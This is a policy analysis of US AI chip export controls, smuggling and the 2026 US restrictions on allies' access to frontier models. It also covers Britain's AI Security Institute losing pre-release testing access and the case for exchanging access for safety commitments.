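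Export controls exist to protect American national security and foreign policy, which probably explains some of the pattern. The officials who run them know how to ask where a chip is and who owns the company using it, but they are less able to judge whether a Brazilian laboratory has tested a model properly. Bodies such as CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, have that expertise, and licence conditions could require buyers to use it.

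### Compliance and smuggling

The best-known recent case of suspected chip diversion to China involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and mentions reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. The larger figure may include orders not yet delivered. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

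Courts have dealt with much smaller amounts. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. At $25,000 each, those would be worth about $16.5 billion, and the two cases together come to about 3% of that. Prosecutors may need more time, but these figures would probably not deter smugglers.

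Until November, renting chips abroad was also a legal alternative to smuggling, and the data centre's owner could truthfully declare that the chips had never left Malaysia. Part of the diversion problem was therefore a gap in the rules. If BIS has closed that gap, some renters may turn to smuggled chips.

Pressure seems to have some effect on governments. The Vanguard USA reports that a few days before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Electricity use is a useful check on declared imports, because an operator that declares 10,000 chips but uses only enough power for 2,000 may have sent the rest elsewhere. But this is only a plan, and Malaysia may want the information for its own reasons, since data centres put heavy demands on its power grid.

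The evidence does not yet cover the new rule, which has been in force for only a few weeks. Existing data centres have until February to apply for licences. A fall in Chinese rentals next year would suggest that the controls work, provided that smuggling did not also rise.

### Can Chinese chips replace American ones?

The United States loses its leverage if buyers can get good chips elsewhere. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Production has presumably grown since then, but Chinese demand has grown too, and a country in Southeast Asia can buy only the chips left over.

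In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. The government distanced itself from the announcement within about a day. Earlier that month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Huawei's chips were available as a substitute, but they were scarce and politically risky to use, so Malaysia's access to American chips kept most of its value.

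China itself has less reason to accept safety conditions in return for chips. During 2025 its authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell there. The Chinese government evidently values independence highly, and it would be unlikely to accept inspections or limits on development in return for better chips. In November 2026 the United States was also letting limited numbers of the more powerful H200 into China under licence, without requiring buyers to accept safety duties.

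### For and against using chips as leverage

A shortage of chips makes the threat to withhold them more credible. When demand exceeds supply, a company that cannot sell to Malaysia can sell the same chips to another buyer, perhaps at the same price. In Buchner and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, Europe lost something by excluding the United States from shared research and could not make up for it. Withholding chips would cost more in a glut, because they would go unsold.

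Buyers also need new chips every few years, so the supplier can repeatedly check whether they have kept their promises. The American government used this advantage when it approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days.

Nvidia has argued the opposite. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that they had reduced the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. In his view, they gave Chinese competitors a reason to improve and the customers to pay for it. Nvidia also lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The company had billions of dollars at stake, but its argument about Chinese competitors is plausible, because Huawei would find it harder to raise money for better chips if Chinese companies could buy as many as they liked from Nvidia.

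That argument applies most strongly to China, which can afford to build its own chip industry and would probably try to do so anyway. It is weaker for Thailand or Brazil. If the United States asked them to accept a modest obligation, their alternative would be to wait years for Chinese chips. A very demanding obligation could lead them to refuse, especially if China offered chips without conditions.

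A more general objection is that the rules are unpredictable. Within two years, the United States published a worldwide system of allocations, abandoned it, negotiated separate terms with Gulf states and imposed licences on five countries that had been able to buy without them. Singapore and Malaysia lost easy access because of what private companies within their borders might have done, and nobody had offered them an agreement on AI safety. A government in that position could conclude that signing one would not protect it from the next change.

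A written exchange would answer part of this objection. BIS could, for instance, promise an easier licence to any country that required developers to submit advanced models for testing before release and that met a published standard of export enforcement. Most of the five countries have few frontier developers, so the testing duty would be a light burden on them. It would also do little for safety at first, since most frontier models come from the United States and China. Safety would improve more if the United States accepted the same duty for its own developers, which no American chip condition has yet included.

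## What happened in 2026 when access to the strongest models was withheld from allies?

In 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to AI models as well as chips. In June it barred all foreigners from two new Anthropic models, a ban that lasted 18 days. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them. The White House reportedly dropped that request in October. The United States is not known to have asked an allied government to accept a safety duty in return in either case.

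### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Before the ban, the company had let selected health care, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to scan their own systems, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Fable 5, released in early June, was a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against misuse.

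On 12 June, three days after that release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to its own foreign employees. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so organisations using the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep it.

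The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but independent security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the Commerce Department. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the experts accepted that Anthropic's models could write working exploits, but said other models could too.

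The G7 summit opened in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, country representatives discussed wider access for "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. European leaders also met Donald Trump and AI executives at the summit, but they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

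The first trusted partners allowed to use Mythos 5 were more than 100 US companies and institutions, which the government approved on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls completely. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but overseas organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that Anthropic planned to work with US officials on extending access to these organisations.

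The order may have stemmed partly from an earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But the dispute cannot be the full explanation, because OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it to a small group of vetted partners.

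### Britain's testers lose their early look

AISI tests new models before their release, but it has no legal power to demand access to them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It depends on the goodwill of developers, most of which are American.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. At first it was unclear whether this was a one-off decision by Anthropic. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, Business Standard reported.

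An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. Yet AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if American reviewers saw Astra first. In that case, the policy delayed British testing of some models and prevented pre-release testing of others that developers launched sooner.

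The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's access returned after 17 days, but they are counting the days between the two newspaper reports. If AISI received Mythos 5.1 on the day of the reversal, it got the model 40 days after launch.

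AISI has continued to test new American models. On 1 December it announced that two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help.

### The unpublished review

The September request is consistent with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. RUSI explains that the order set up a voluntary system in which the US government previews the most capable models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the system covers.

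Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed as an open question whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

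An ally therefore knows that American officials go first, but not which models they will review or how long each review will take. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when EU officials may demand information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it. Those powers might not have helped in June, because a European demand could not have cancelled an American export ban. Anthropic would have had to break either the American rules or the European ones.

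Delay also makes access less valuable. In the earlier illustration, a four-month lead over open models gives members a premium of 5, and they need at least 4. If an American review delays the allies' access by more than about 24 days, their premium falls below 4. The June suspension alone would have used up three-quarters of those 24 days.

### Does it make sense for the United States to go first?

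The American argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws quickly lets its first users repair their systems before attackers can exploit those flaws, and each new user adds to the risk that the model will be stolen. If the United States expects to be the main target, it has reason to want a head start.

But this argument better supports delaying access for organisations that want to use a model than for a testing body. AISI looks for dangers that the developer may be able to fix before launch. Suppose American testers miss four serious flaws in a model. If AISI finds two of them and the developer fixes those, the public gets a model with two fewer serious flaws. The benefit is smaller if AISI and the American testers run much the same tests, which is possible, since some American evaluators use AISI's software. But any benefit goes to everyone who uses the model, including Americans.

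The American testing body, formerly called CAISI and now CAISSI, is also much smaller than AISI. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It would be hard to argue that its review makes AISI's unnecessary, though it may still do good work in private, perhaps with help from better-funded intelligence agencies.

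The Zero Energy network shows what AISI can contribute. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so the test revealed a large jump in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about the result, including the lack of human defenders and a configuration mistake that made the attack easier. Even so, a developer or government would want to know about such a jump before release.

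Even when both governments test a model, they may not agree about the results. American officials and AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government still suspended the model over what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases.

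One compromise would be to let AISI test a model at the same time as the American reviewers, on servers the developer controls. AISI would not need a copy of the weights, so the added risk of theft would be fairly small. American organisations could still start repairing their systems before foreign companies got the model.

### Refusals and conditional offers

Issue linkage requires an offer that the other side can accept. The events of 2026 mostly lacked one.

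| Decision | What would have opened access | Known safety duty for allied governments |
|---|---|---|
| June order | An export licence or withdrawal of the order | None |
| G7 talks | Recognition as a trusted partner | None |
| September request | Completion of an American review | None |
| October reversal | The White House had dropped its request | None |

The June order refused access based on nationality. It treated an ally with strict AI laws the same as one with none, so it gave neither a reason to make its laws stricter. In principle the government could have granted export licences with conditions, but it is not known to have offered allies such licences before it lifted the controls.

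In September, access depended on a condition that only the United States could meet. Britain could not speed up the American review by testing more models or tightening its own rules.

The G7 talks came closest to linking access to safety obligations. The United States could have required countries on the list of trusted partners to protect the models from theft, share test results or regulate their own developers. None of these conditions appears in the accounts of the talks, though someone may have raised them in private.

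The October reversal also does not seem to have stopped Britain from calling for international regulation, if that was what the United States wanted. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for such regulation. Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in late November that he hoped to reach a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

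The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested a trade unrelated to AI safety. He wrote that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. There is no sign that the White House made such an offer, but the remark shows how easily a supplier could attach an unrelated demand to access.

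Withholding models from AISI was in one respect the reverse of linkage, because it denied access to a contributor to safety rather than a free-rider. Britain was already funding tests whose results can make a model safer everywhere, and the White House's request stopped part of that work.

The US government struck something like a linkage bargain with Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote when he withdrew the controls that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic regained its foreign customers and took on duties that could plausibly make its models safer. The government could presumably restore the controls if Anthropic broke the agreement.

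Later American demands were also made of companies. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord each promised to have its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments would be useful in an international bargain because allies could ask for them in return for taking on duties of their own. So far the United States has sought them without offering other countries anything or asking anything of them.

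### How allied governments responded

The loss of access strengthened an existing argument for relying less on American suppliers. RUSI noted in June that the European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which included a proposed law to expand the infrastructure behind frontier AI. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had also announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Projects of this size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the June order probably caused neither, though it may have made both easier to defend.

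Building on open models is a cheaper way for a country to become less dependent. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries to do so, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a shift would reduce the access premium even if open models improved no faster than before, because a government that has trained its staff on Qwen and adapted its systems to it has less use for an American model.

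Britain made the clearest commitment of public money. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government presented the money as protection for infrastructure, public services and businesses, not as a response to Washington. Judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the American budget, £120 million is about twice AISI's annual funding. It will pay for staff and better tests, but it doesn't give AISI the power to make developers hand over their models.

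The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Britain could ban the sale of models that AISI has not tested. But if Washington told a developer not to share its model with AISI, Britain would have to do without the model or allow its sale untested. The threat of a ban would be more convincing if the European Union made the same demand, because the developer would risk losing a far larger market.

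Britain has also looked for other partners. Britain and Norway said they would explore cooperation on compute and share expertise in testing in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, published after a meeting on 12 November. The statement sets out intentions, and neither country has frontier models that could replace American ones.

Meanwhile, NATO was using more American AI. In November, OpenAI said it was giving the alliance's core institutions access to its advanced cyber-defence models, and that NATO had used as many as 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* adds that OpenAI also works with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI says the access is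 for trusted defenders doing authorised security work. This condition limits how they use the models but does not require any government to make AI safer.

These arrangements suggest that American access remained valuable despite the restrictions. European agencies still wanted the models, presumably because Europe had none as good. The United States is therefore in a strong position to ask for safety duties, although each new arrangement without them makes them a little harder to add later.

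Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the US government should not have withheld Mythos from the other Five Eyes countries. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that she wants Australia to have priority access to the best American models and believes that high standards lead the rest of the world to follow. She did not propose making access conditional on those standards, but the two ideas would fit together well.

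Anthropic is also considering Australia as a second location for the data centres that train its models. That could give Australia bargaining power, because a government that hosts a developer's training can ask to inspect it and threaten to interrupt it. In June, America's allies had nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic.
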